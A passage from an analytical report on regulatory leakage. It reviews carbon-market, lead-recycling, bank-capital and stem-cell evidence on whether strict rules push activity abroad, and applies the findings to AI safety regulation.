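A few simulations do support the claim that restraint backfires. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) cites a 2005 study by Mustafa Babiker in which leakage ranges from 25 to 130 percent, depending on how companies compete and how easily customers can replace one country's goods with another's. The rate exceeds 100 percent when customers see no difference between domestic and foreign goods and a few large companies dominate each industry. Production then moves to developing countries, where factories become cheaper to run as they grow.

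Some of these assumptions fit AI better than the standard ones do. A few large companies dominate frontier AI, they benefit from economies of scale, and many customers can switch models easily. Applying the carbon literature's 14 percent figure to AI would therefore be a mistake. But Babiker's result also requires that foreign producers can expand, which a shortage of chips could prevent.

Models at the other extreme have negative leakage. Misch and Wingender describe one in which companies that must use less energy use more of other resources, such as workers or equipment, and so draw them away from unregulated companies, which then produce and emit less. A safety rule for AI could have a similar effect if it led developers to hire engineers whom less careful rivals would otherwise have recruited.

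### Why the estimates differ

Both large reviews used regressions to find out which assumptions raise or lower the simulated leakage rate. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Change in the simulation | Branger and Quirion | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers a further 10 percent of world emissions | about −1.3 | about −4.8 |
| Measures against leakage, such as charges on imports | about −6 | about −9 |
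| Customers replace domestic goods with foreign ones more easily | about +3.4 | no clear effect |
| A CGE model instead of a narrower model | about +6 | about −17 |

The reviews agree that leakage falls as more countries join. A larger group leaves fewer places for production to move to, and the drop can be large if the new member is a major rival. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which leakage through the competition channel falls from 28 percent to 3 percent when China joins the EU's effort.

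Branger and Quirion disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether CGE models give higher or lower leakage rates than narrower models, probably because their samples contain different kinds of narrower models. Most of those in Branger and Quirion's sample leave out the energy channel and so miss part of the leakage. Many of those in Chen and colleagues' sample cover energy markets or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is likely to be high.

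Neither regression accounts for how far fuel producers cut output when prices fall, which Cameron and Baudry identify as the most important number for the energy channel. If producers cut output sharply, the price recovers and little extra fuel is burned abroad, but if they keep producing as much as before, the price falls until others buy all the fuel that the regulated region gave up. Branger and Quirion had to omit this elasticity because most studies didn't report it.

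Simulations disagree even about whether a stricter rule raises or lowers the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion compare two in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10, 20 and 30 percent. As the cuts deepen, the leakage rate falls from 32 to 29 to 27 percent in one simulation and rises from 15 to 18 to 21 percent in the other. A forecast for a light AI rule therefore might not show even whether the leakage rate would rise or fall under a strict one.

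All these factors together explain only about half of the variation among Branger and Quirion's estimates. Where the estimates agree, the agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all the CGE models use the same trade database, 14 of the 25 studies come from one special issue of a journal, and economists can adjust a model whose results look unusual. Still, the simulations seem more likely to overstate leakage than to understate it, at least in the aggregate. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that they usually give higher rates than studies of what happened afterwards, although IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* (2024) cites two recent measured averages, 13 and 25 percent, that are close to the simulated ones.

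### What managers said they would do

Many simulations can't show companies relocating, because they assume that factories and equipment stay where they are. For *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) instead interviewed managers by telephone at about 800 manufacturers in six European countries. Some, but not all, of the companies were in the EU's emissions trading scheme, which requires them to hold a permit for every tonne they emit.

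The interviewers asked managers whether they expected carbon pricing to make them move production abroad or close the site. They scored each answer from 1 (no effect) to 5 (closure or complete relocation). A score of 3 meant losing at least a tenth of production or jobs.

According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' summary of the results, companies in the trading scheme were up to 10 percent more likely than the others to say they would consider downsizing in Europe. Misch and Wingender describe the overall tendency to downsize or relocate as relatively small, but note that it varied widely between industries and companies.

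Managers had a reason to exaggerate how likely their companies were to leave, because the EU was giving free permits to industries it thought might do so. They reported small effects anyway, which makes the finding more convincing. But they were predicting their response to prices they had not yet faced. The survey also couldn't count factories that companies would later decide to build outside Europe, or sales that foreign rivals would gain.

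Martin and colleagues used the answers to check whether the free permits were going to the right companies. Suppose one factory would stay without any free permits and another would leave unless it got 1,000. A government that gives each factory 500 wastes the first factory's permits and still loses the second factory. Martin and colleagues therefore argue that each permit should go where it most reduces the chance of relocation, weighted by the damage relocation would do.

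The EU's rules were far from this. Martin and colleagues estimated in an earlier version of their paper that the rules overcompensated industry by about €6.7 billion a year. A better allocation could have cut the total risk of job losses by two thirds without giving away any more. If managers did exaggerate, the overpayment was larger.

Part of the problem was that the EU used both carbon intensity and trade with other countries to identify industries at risk of leaving. *On the empirical content of carbon leakage criteria*, which draws on interviews with almost 400 managers at regulated companies, found that carbon intensity was closely related to that risk but overall trade exposure was not. Yet most of the exemptions went to industries with high trade exposure.

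### AI companies' warnings and what followed

No comparable survey of AI companies exists, so the debate relies on what companies choose to say publicly. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but might leave the EU if it could not. Abiri cites the remark as an example of how companies resist regulation. Altman also said he had heard that the EU would soften the draft, which suggests he was bargaining over its terms.

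Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI did not withdraw from Europe, although some developers have released products later there than elsewhere.

Even if OpenAI had left Europe, the danger might not have moved. Altman was talking about no longer serving European customers, not about developing models in a less careful country. OpenAI would have lost revenue and Europeans a supplier, but the company would have gone on training its models in the United States.

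The next prominent warnings concerned SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced it, replied that a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters, because it covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so the prediction was not tested.

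A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that it could discourage entrepreneurs from building in California. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with the EU's code or with federal testing agreements as a substitute, a request for fewer overlapping rules rather than a threat to leave. Both companies kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

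This outcome counts against predictions that any AI safety law would drive developers away. It is weak evidence about stricter laws, because publishing a framework burdens a frontier developer far less than delaying a model by six months would. It is also weak evidence about national rules, because a company can leave California and keep its American suppliers, investors and customers, but leaving the United States would be much harder.

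OpenAI made a different argument in its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy. It said that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states' AI laws, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted the federal government to override such laws. It also warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", in a passage Abiri quotes.

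OpenAI predicted that foreign rivals would grow, not that any company would move, so its forecast does not describe regulatory arbitrage in the usual sense. OpenAI's later decisions to stay in California and sign the EU's code therefore don't show that the prediction was wrong. Testing it would require the kind of documented case that ITIF's argument also lacks.

### When to believe a threat

A company loses almost nothing by threatening to leave, and it may win a weaker rule, a subsidy or an exemption. Companies that plan to stay therefore have nearly as much reason to make the threat as companies that plan to go.

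Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company would leave. If 90 percent of companies that would leave make threats, and 60 percent of those that would stay also do, hearing a threat should raise the government's estimate only to about 14 percent. If the company instead does something expensive, such as leasing a site abroad and moving staff there, and 90 percent of companies that would leave but only 10 percent of those that would stay would do the same, the estimate should rise to 50 percent.

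A threat also deserves more weight if leaving would let the company escape the rule. Leaving would not have exempted a company from SB 1047, if Wiener was right about whom the bill covered. But if a law applied only to training runs inside a state, a developer could avoid it by using a data centre across the border and keep selling to the same customers. The sums matter too, because a company has little reason to abandon a market worth $1 billion a year in profit to avoid $50 million in compliance costs. A rule that stopped it from selling its best model there could give it more reason to leave.

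Regulators can reduce the incentive to bluff by asking companies about leaving before they offer any reward for the answer, and by checking the replies against where those companies are signing leases and hiring. Silence does not prove that a company will stay. A company that has decided to build its next data centre abroad may see no advantage in saying why, particularly if it still needs the goodwill of the government whose rule it is avoiding.

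## Studies of factories after pollution rules tightened

After a rule takes effect, researchers can check what companies did instead of asking what they plan to do. Much of this research is about factories, because governments have tightened pollution rules many times and keep records of factories' locations, emissions and trade. Economists call a country a pollution haven if it attracts dirty industry because its rules are lax.

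To measure a rule's effect, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. Many early studies compared strict and lax places at a single point in time, which can mislead because a place may have adopted strict rules because it had many factories. According to *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants* (2014), early research suggested that environmental rules had little influence on where firms built new plants. Later studies, which followed places or firms over several years, found that differences in rules between states and counties did matter.

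The most convincing studies also compare factories affected by a new rule with similar factories that were not. They subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If pollution falls by 50 percent near regulated factories and by 10 percent near unregulated ones, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 40 percentage points. Two well-designed studies that use this method reach different conclusions about whether dirty production moves abroad.

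### Battery recycling in the United States and Mexico

In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2021), Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen used this change to study companies that recover lead from used lead-acid batteries. These companies produce about 90 percent of the refined lead made in the United States, and their plants can release a lot of lead into the air.

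Tanaka and colleagues first checked whether the new limit reduced lead in the air at home. They used air monitors within two miles of plants that emitted lead to compare places where the air had exceeded the new limit before 2009 with places where it had not. Lead fell by 0.242 micrograms more in the places that had exceeded the limit, a difference equal to 44 percent of their earlier average of 0.549. Most of the plants in those places were battery recyclers.

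They also found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008 but quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test put the break in the trend between May and August 2009, within months of the new limit. Lead output from battery recycling in the United States fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014, and only 10 of the 15 plants operating in 2007 were still open at the end of that period.

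Mexican recyclers grew quickly over the same period. Their value added (the value of what they produce minus the cost of what they buy in) rose by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, after rising by 62 percent between 2003 and 2008. Other Mexican industries in the same broad metals sector grew by 78 percent in the earlier period but shrank by 2 percent in the later one, so a general boom cannot explain the recyclers' growth.

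Finally, Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers who lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away. Near the plants, the share of babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5 percent. In Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8 percent. They found no significant effect among mothers who used private or other public hospitals. The increase began in 2009, with no obvious trend before then.

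This is strong evidence that the rule moved the industry, because the timing fits at every step. The evidence on health is a little weaker. Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City in those years, so the study cannot show how much more lead the mothers breathed. The effect is also larger than most earlier research would predict. One study of industrial plant openings in the United States found that low birthweight rose by only 0.2 percentage points within a mile. Tanaka and colleagues think the difference is plausible because battery recyclers emit so much lead and because the mothers affected were unusually vulnerable.

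The study does not show whether the American rule did more harm than good overall. It does not compare the tonnes of recycling lost in the United States with the tonnes gained in Mexico, so it gives no leakage rate. The relative harm, *r*, is also unknown. It compares the harm from a Mexican plant with the harm an American plant did before the rule, when both countries had the same limit, so the later tenfold gap between the limits does not give its value. Mexican plants may still have been dirtier in practice.

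The remaining American plants probably became cleaner too. Lead in the air near the affected plants fell by 44 percent while national output fell by only 13 percent, and closures alone are unlikely to explain the difference. To find the net effect, researchers would need to compare the health gains around American plants with the losses around Mexican ones, but Tanaka and colleagues did not measure the American gains.

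### Multinationals under the EU carbon market

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested their model of leakage within a company, described above, on 1,122 multinationals, using data from 2007 to 2014. Of these, 261 owned at least one site covered by the EU's emissions trading system. The system exempts sites below certain sizes, so the researchers could compare regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same industries.

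The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data for investors. For each company, the researchers calculated the share of worldwide emissions that came from Europe. If regulated companies were moving dirty production abroad, that share should have fallen faster for them than for the others. A recession or new product that affects the whole company equally does not distort this share.

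The share did not fall faster at the regulated companies. The difference between the two groups was close to zero, including among manufacturers the European Commission considered most likely to leave and companies with operations in countries with weak climate policies. The regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9 percent relative to the others, and their emissions elsewhere did not rise significantly.

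A study may find no effect only because it was too imprecise to detect one. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore calculated the largest leakage compatible with their data, about 14 percent of the European reductions. For companies that already had emissions in Europe when they first reported, the maximum was about 6 percent.

The companies supplied the figures themselves, but these matched independently verified emissions at European sites fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88. A larger problem is that the data begin two years after the carbon market opened, so they don't cover any period before the rule. The researchers argue that the market can have had little effect in those two years because permits were plentiful. They also acknowledge that something else affecting only one region could have hidden some leakage.

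The rule they tested was also quite weak. Permits cost about €10 per tonne on average over the period, falling from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and most industrial companies received many of theirs free. A company that pollutes less can sell its spare free permits, but it usually stops receiving them if it closes its European factory, so they are partly a payment for staying. Free permits may also have weakened the pressure to cut emissions. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, notes that industrial emissions fell by less than 9 percent between 2013 and 2022, while emissions in the more strictly regulated energy sector fell by nearly 30 percent.

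The study also leaves out any sales that regulated companies lost to foreign rivals, as noted earlier.

### Evidence from trade and investment

Studies that look beyond a single company tend to find more movement, though not always to careless countries. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, examined American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, when amendments to the Clean Air Act imposed much stricter rules on some factories than on others. The amendments led regulated companies to produce 9 percent more abroad and hold 5.3 percent more assets there. But heavily regulated companies did not expand disproportionately in developing countries. Some of the work seems to have moved abroad, but not to places with much weaker rules, in which case *r* may have been close to 1.

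The leakage rate is the increase in foreign output divided by the decrease in home output, so a 9 percent rise in foreign output is not a 9 percent leakage rate. Suppose a company makes 100 units at home and 50 abroad, and a rule leads it to make 20 fewer at home. A 9 percent rise abroad is 4.5 units, so the leakage rate is 4.5 / 20, or about 23 percent. If the company had made only 10 units abroad, the same 9 percent rise would be 0.9 units, and the leakage rate would be 4.5 percent.

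The same caution applies to research on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for most rich countries and none for developing ones. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated the carbon that factories emitted in making traded goods. For countries with binding limits, the carbon emitted in making their imports from countries without limits rose by about 8 percent. These imports also became about 3 percent more carbon-intensive, which suggests some production moved to dirtier factories.

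A related analysis, Felbermayr (2018), is the best support in the climate literature for the argument against unilateral restraint. It reports that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with limits but did not affect their carbon footprints, which count emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it was made. Taken literally, this would mean that extra carbon in trade offset the whole reduction, so *L* was close to 1.

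That figure doesn't deserve much weight, because the analysis compares 1995–2000 with 2004–2007, and China joined the World Trade Organization between those periods. Rich countries would have imported far more Chinese goods even without Kyoto, and that increase is hard to separate from the treaty's effect. Felbermayr tries to account for the fact that countries chose whether to accept limits. He predicts their choice from whether they ratified the treaty on the International Criminal Court, which should have little direct effect on emissions. But finding no effect on footprints could also mean that the data are too noisy to reveal one.

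Two studies that used the Carbon Disclosure Project's data reached different conclusions. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs found that companies with headquarters in countries with stricter environmental laws emit less at home and more abroad. Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs measured strictness with a broad index of national rules, whereas Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined a single policy, a carbon market. A broad index may reflect the combined effect of many rules that each seem too weak to matter. It may also reflect other features of strict countries, which are often rich and have high wages, so their companies would move some manufacturing abroad anyway. The carbon market study has a better comparison group but addresses a narrower question.

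Studies of the carbon market's effect on trade also disagree. Colmer, Martin and colleagues, in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, found that the market cut regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no sign that they had outsourced production to unregulated companies or markets. Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, found that the market raised the carbon content of the EU's imports, so some leakage occurred.

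Chen and colleagues reviewed both simulations and studies of what happened after carbon markets opened. When they combined the more reliable studies, they found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on emissions within companies, but a clear effect on where companies invest. Both findings could be true, because a company may keep an old factory running in Europe for decades while building its next one elsewhere. A study that ends after a few years will record the investment but not the emissions that follow.

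The evidence on investment needs care because many of these studies count new foreign subsidiaries, giving a sales office the same weight as a steelworks. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports that the carbon market caused no increase in foreign investment for the vast majority of regulated German companies that operate internationally. The increase in Germany came from a small group of companies that were easier to move because they had relatively little fixed equipment.

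Leakage seems easiest between parts of one country. Under China's regional carbon markets, regulated companies shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies, even though permits cost only about $5 per tonne. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, regulated companies also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, which is negative leakage. In the north-eastern United States, a carbon market for power stations led the region to burn less coal and import electricity from gas-fired plants in nearby states. Because the activity moved to cleaner plants, *r* was below 1 and total emissions could still fall.

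### What happened as carbon prices rose

The carbon market studies would be more useful for judging strict rules if they covered years when polluting was expensive. Research published since 2024 partly does this. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, used satellite data on steel and cement plants in 140 countries. The average carbon price across these plants rose from $1.40 to $10.90 per tonne between January 2015 and December 2021. The average is low because most plants paid nothing.

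Teusch and colleagues found that each extra dollar on the carbon price reduced a plant's emissions by about 1.3 percent, but higher emissions abroad, known as leakage, offset about 13 percent of the reductions. Imports rose, but countries did not buy more from dirtier producers. The researchers suggest that leakage was moderate partly because governments gave the affected industries free permits and other support, and partly because differences in carbon prices were still too small to change trade much.

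An average can hide industries where leakage is serious. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for each of 14 manufacturing industries across 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3 percent, but the mean was 14 percent because a minority of industries leaked far more. Rates were highest in small countries open to trade and in industries such as basic metals. Carbon taxes and permit markets made imports more carbon-intensive, while support for clean technology and rules that did not rely on prices tended to make them less so.

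*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (2024) is the most direct recent challenge to the finding of no leakage within companies. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert mapped almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and estimated emissions around each one from 2010 to 2019. They first compared companies from France, which introduced a carbon tax in 2014, with companies from Germany, which did not. After the tax was introduced, emissions around the French companies' African subsidiaries rose by about 2.4 percent more than those around the German companies' subsidiaries.

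The researchers then measured how heavily each company depended on European countries with high carbon prices. A rise of one standard deviation in this exposure (a fairly typical difference between companies) increased emissions around its African subsidiaries by more than 2 percent. The effect was larger in African countries with weaker environmental policies. Exposed companies also reduced investment and employment in Europe, but their worldwide totals did not change significantly, as one would expect if they had moved some operations.

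These results are compatible with those of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, because Africa accounts for only a small part of most multinationals' emissions. If African sites produced 3 percent of a company's emissions outside Europe, a 2 percent rise there would increase the total by only 0.06 percent, far too little to show up in company-wide data. In *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes*, Känzig, Marenz and Olbert conclude that this leakage is unlikely to undermine Europe's reductions. The main weakness of the study is that its data cover the area around each subsidiary, so a neighbouring factory or a growing town can affect the estimate.

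Economists at the European Central Bank are more worried about carbon leakage. In their VoxEU column, *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, they use data from 2005 to 2018 and describe leakage in regulated industries as "less negligible than previously identified".

These studies cover, at most, the beginning of the period in which European permits became expensive. Prices have moved between €60 and €100 per tonne in recent years, several times the level Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied. The EU is also withdrawing free permits for some industries as it introduces a charge on imports. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, notes that, according to forecasts, the risk of leakage will grow as prices rise unless governments take measures against it.

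Free permits have protected steelmakers from carbon costs. Sandbag, a climate research group, calculates that a producer of hot-rolled steel would normally receive free permits for 1.265 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. At a 2026 price of €75.36, these are worth about €95. The EU's first step withdraws 2.5 percent of them, which costs the producer €2.38 per tonne of steel, a fortieth of the cost of losing them all. Studies of the past decade therefore provide little evidence of how steelmakers will behave once they have to pay the full price.

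### Why the batteries moved

The battery recyclers and the European manufacturers differed in several ways at once, so two studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

| | Battery recycling | EU carbon market to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in standards | American limit ten times stricter than Mexico's | About €10 per tonne, against no carbon price in most countries |
| Compensation for staying | No free permits | Many free permits |
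| Ease of transport | Used batteries and lead are fairly easy to ship | Varies; cement is heavy and cheap, so long journeys cost a lot relative to its value |
| Destination | Existing recyclers in a neighbouring country | Companies' existing sites abroad |

Expensive pollution controls give companies a reason to move, but earlier research cited by Tanaka and colleagues found that industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be hard to move. In heavy industry, for example, a company that abandons a working steelworks has to build another. Tanaka and colleagues describe battery recycling as unusual because its pollution is expensive to control and both its raw material and its product are easy to transport.

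Yet the cost they estimate for meeting the new limit is surprisingly small, at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants together. The industry produced about a million tonnes of lead a year, so this comes to roughly $10 per tonne, when lead was selling for around $2,000 a tonne. The average may hide much higher costs at a few old plants, and areas that broke the limit also faced further restrictions. But if the estimate is roughly right, a modest cost was enough to shift recycling to Mexico, because shipping batteries there was cheap and Mexican recyclers could expand.

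Companies needed somewhere to move polluting work, but having a place did not always lead them to move it. European multinationals already had sites abroad and mostly did not shift emissions to them. The law left few places other than Mexico to send American batteries. Most countries have ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste that in principle bars them from trading such waste with a non-member unless the two have a separate agreement. The United States has not ratified it and has agreements only with Canada and Mexico. The exception for separate agreements therefore made the move to Mexico possible, and a condition in the agreement with Mexico might have prevented some of the damage.

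On these criteria, AI resembles both industries. A finished model is even easier to transport than a battery, because a company can send it across a border at almost no cost. The data centre that trained the model is more like a steelworks, because it is expensive to build and needs a lot of power. A rule on selling or releasing a model might therefore move activity differently from a rule on training it.

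### Do strict rules make companies more competitive?

Some supporters of regulation go further and argue that companies have no reason to leave because strict rules are good for them. The economist Michael Porter made this case in the 1990s. *Carbon intensity and corporate performance* (Cameron and Garrone, 2024) describes two versions of the Porter hypothesis. In the weak version, well-designed rules lead companies to invent or invest in cleaner methods. In the strong version, these changes also raise productivity and profits, leaving companies better off than they would have been without the rules.

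The weak version, that regulation encourages innovation, has reasonable support. Several studies found that the EU carbon market encouraged regulated companies to invest in green innovation. The strong version, that this innovation saves companies more than the rules cost them, is harder to believe, because a company that could save money by using less energy would seem to have a reason to do so without a rule. It can still be true if managers overlook savings until a rule makes them look, or if no company wants to pay for research that competitors will copy.

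Reviews of the carbon market's early years found no significant effect on companies' economic performance. This counts against the claim that the rule badly damaged European industry, but it is not evidence of a benefit. Later work co-written by Dechezleprêtre found that regulated companies' revenue and fixed assets increased. Part of this increase may have come from the subsidy of free permits rather than the limit on pollution, because companies could raise their prices as if they had paid for the permits and keep the difference as profit.

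Cameron and Garrone studied about 1,200 industrial companies between 2013 and 2020, when free permits were less generous. Companies that reduced their emissions per unit of output performed about the same or slightly better. But by then the market covered most large industrial sites, which left no suitable group of unregulated companies for comparison. The study could therefore test whether companies in the market gained by becoming cleaner, but not whether they gained from being in it. The improvements were also mostly small gains in efficiency, which cost much less than replacing a steelmaker's whole production process.

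The most recent evidence is less favourable. Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) reports that recent changes in EU carbon pricing measurably hurt regulated companies' financial performance, although the effects appear manageable. On balance, a moderate rule will probably cost companies a little and produce some useful innovation, but it is unlikely to pay for itself.

These studies may still miss some of the benefits, because they follow companies that a rule already covers. Abiri cites Tesla and BYD as examples of what environmental standards can achieve. Both make electric cars and gained from rules that burdened older carmakers, so a study of the older carmakers would record only the burden.

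## Studies of banks and laboratories after rules tightened

Factories are expensive to abandon, which may help explain why European manufacturers mostly did not move. A bank can lend abroad without building anything, and a scientist can leave an experiment to a colleague in another country, so tighter rules on lending and research should push more activity abroad than rules on factories do. Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada (2023), in *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk*, note that banks' cross-border claims grew from $7.8 trillion in 1995 to $32.9 trillion in 2007.

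### Why bank capital is a safety cost

A bank funds its loans with money it owes to depositors and other creditors and with money from its shareholders, known as capital. When borrowers fail to repay, the shareholders lose first. A bank with £100 million of loans and £10 million of capital can lose £10 million before its depositors are at risk. A capital requirement sets the minimum ratio of capital to loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

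Banks usually find capital more expensive than debt, because the tax system favours debt and investors may suspect that a bank selling new shares knows they are overpriced. Some economists doubt that the extra cost is large. A bank that does not want to raise capital to meet a higher requirement has to lend less. Suppose a bank has £100 million of loans and exactly the 10 percent capital it needs, and the regulator raises the requirement to 11 percent. The bank can raise another £1 million of capital or cut its loans to about £91 million. Its depositors are safer either way, but if it cuts its loans, some of its customers have to look for another lender.

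### British banks and their exempt neighbours

Britain provided an unusually good test of where those customers go. Between 1998 and 2007 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8 to 23 percent. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied 104 of these banks, of which 48 were British-owned and 56 were subsidiaries, separate British companies owned by foreign banks. The FSA's requirements did not cover 173 British branches of foreign banks, because a branch is legally part of its parent. Branches followed their home countries' rules, which typically required 8 percent, compared with a British average of about 11 percent.

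The comparison would be misleading if the FSA had raised requirements at banks that were about to lend less anyway. Aiyar and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the FSA based its requirements mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not on its recent finances. They also found that changes in a bank's bad loans did not predict changes in its requirement. To allow for differences in demand for loans, they tracked employment in the industries each bank lent to.

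When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to businesses outside finance fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Aiyar and colleagues found no significant increase in the banks' capital, so the banks seem to have met the new ratio by lending less.

The researchers then compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements reduced those banks' lending growth by 1 percent, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 percent. The average branch lent only £0.63 billion, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. The leakage rate was therefore roughly

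*L* = 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

The branches replaced about a third of the lending that the rule removed. Aiyar and colleagues think the full share replaced was probably higher, because businesses could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. Early results from their follow-up study suggest that leakage was greater inside banking groups that had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. Such a group could move a loan between the two without the customer changing bank.

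With a leakage rate of one third, the rule would do net harm only if a branch's loan were more than three times as dangerous as the loan it replaced. Aiyar and colleagues did not measure the relative danger of the loans. The difference between 8 and 11 percent capital could matter that much, depending on how often banks suffer losses of different sizes. If losses above 8 percent are three times as likely as losses above 11 percent, a bank with the lower ratio is three times as likely to run out of capital. But the higher requirement also made regulated banks better able to absorb losses on all the loans they kept, a benefit that the *L* × *r* test leaves out.

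This leakage happened because the rule depended on a lender's legal form, so it did not require any bank to leave Britain. Regulators have since agreed to apply some temporary increases in capital requirements to foreign banks' lending as well.

### Whether banks seek out weak rules

The British study shows who replaced the lending but not whether banks prefer countries with weak rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2011) examined that question with data on banks from 26 mostly rich countries and their loans and investments in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. It measured the strictness of each country's rules with three international surveys of bank regulators.

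Banks' claims on a typical foreign country grew by 2.9 percent a year. Claims grew about 1 percentage point faster when the home country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, and about 0.8 points more slowly when the receiving country's rules were stricter by the same amount. The same differences in bank supervisors' powers had slightly larger effects, of about 1.3 and 1.2 points. These effects are large compared with average growth but small compared with its standard deviation of 11.3 points, so many other things clearly influenced where banks lent.

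Houston and colleagues also studied 301 large banks and found that those from stricter countries were more likely to own subsidiaries in less strict ones. But weak rules attracted much more money when the receiving country was rich and protected creditors and property well. Banks wanted lighter supervision but also courts that would make borrowers repay. A poor country with weak courts could therefore gain little by relaxing its banking rules, which limits how far a race to the bottom can go.

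This evidence is weaker than the British study's because a government may change its rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues tried several ways around this problem, including predicting a country's rules from characteristics such as its latitude and ethnic diversity. That works only if those characteristics have no other influence on bank flows, which is debatable. The study also gives no leakage rate, because it does not compare the extra lending abroad with any lending lost at home.

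It also does not show whether the lending abroad was riskier. Ongena, Popov and Udell studied this in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, using data on loans by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad if their home countries placed tighter limits on what banks could do. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but less strongly. The pattern was stronger among banks with less efficient supervisors at home.

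This matters for relative harm, *r*, because it suggests that even a company with a careful home regulator may behave less carefully elsewhere. Popov (2012) concluded in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?* that reducing banks' risk-taking in one market may push it into another. The association with home supervision also suggests that regulators can discourage this by watching banks' foreign lending.

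The published version also links lax lending abroad to lower barriers to opening a bank at home, but this finding deserves little weight because a November 2011 draft by Ongena and colleagues linked lax lending to higher barriers.

Banks can also expand by buying foreign rivals. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012 and found that the buyer's country tended to have stronger regulation than the target's. Karolyi has argued that regulatory arbitrage is not always a concern. A buyer from a strict country might relax its standards in its new subsidiary, but it might also bring better controls, which would make lending there safer.

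### American stem cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not to create or study new ones. Companies, donors and state governments could still pay scientists to do both.

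The policy responded to ethical objections to destroying embryos, not to a danger, and it restricted funding without banning any research. But it still shows what happened when the leading country in a new field made some of the work harder.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited any of 16 important stem cell papers named in a June 2001 government report, assuming that almost anyone building on this work would cite at least one. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields at about the same time, but the funding limits applied only to stem cells. If American science was losing ground generally, the loss should have appeared in both fields.

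American stem cell research fell behind that of other countries. Allowing for the trend in RNA interference, its relative output was 51 percent lower in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. The difference for 2007 alone was no longer statistically significant. Some of the early drop probably came from uncertainty rather than the limits themselves, because after the 2000 election scientists did not know what the new president would decide.

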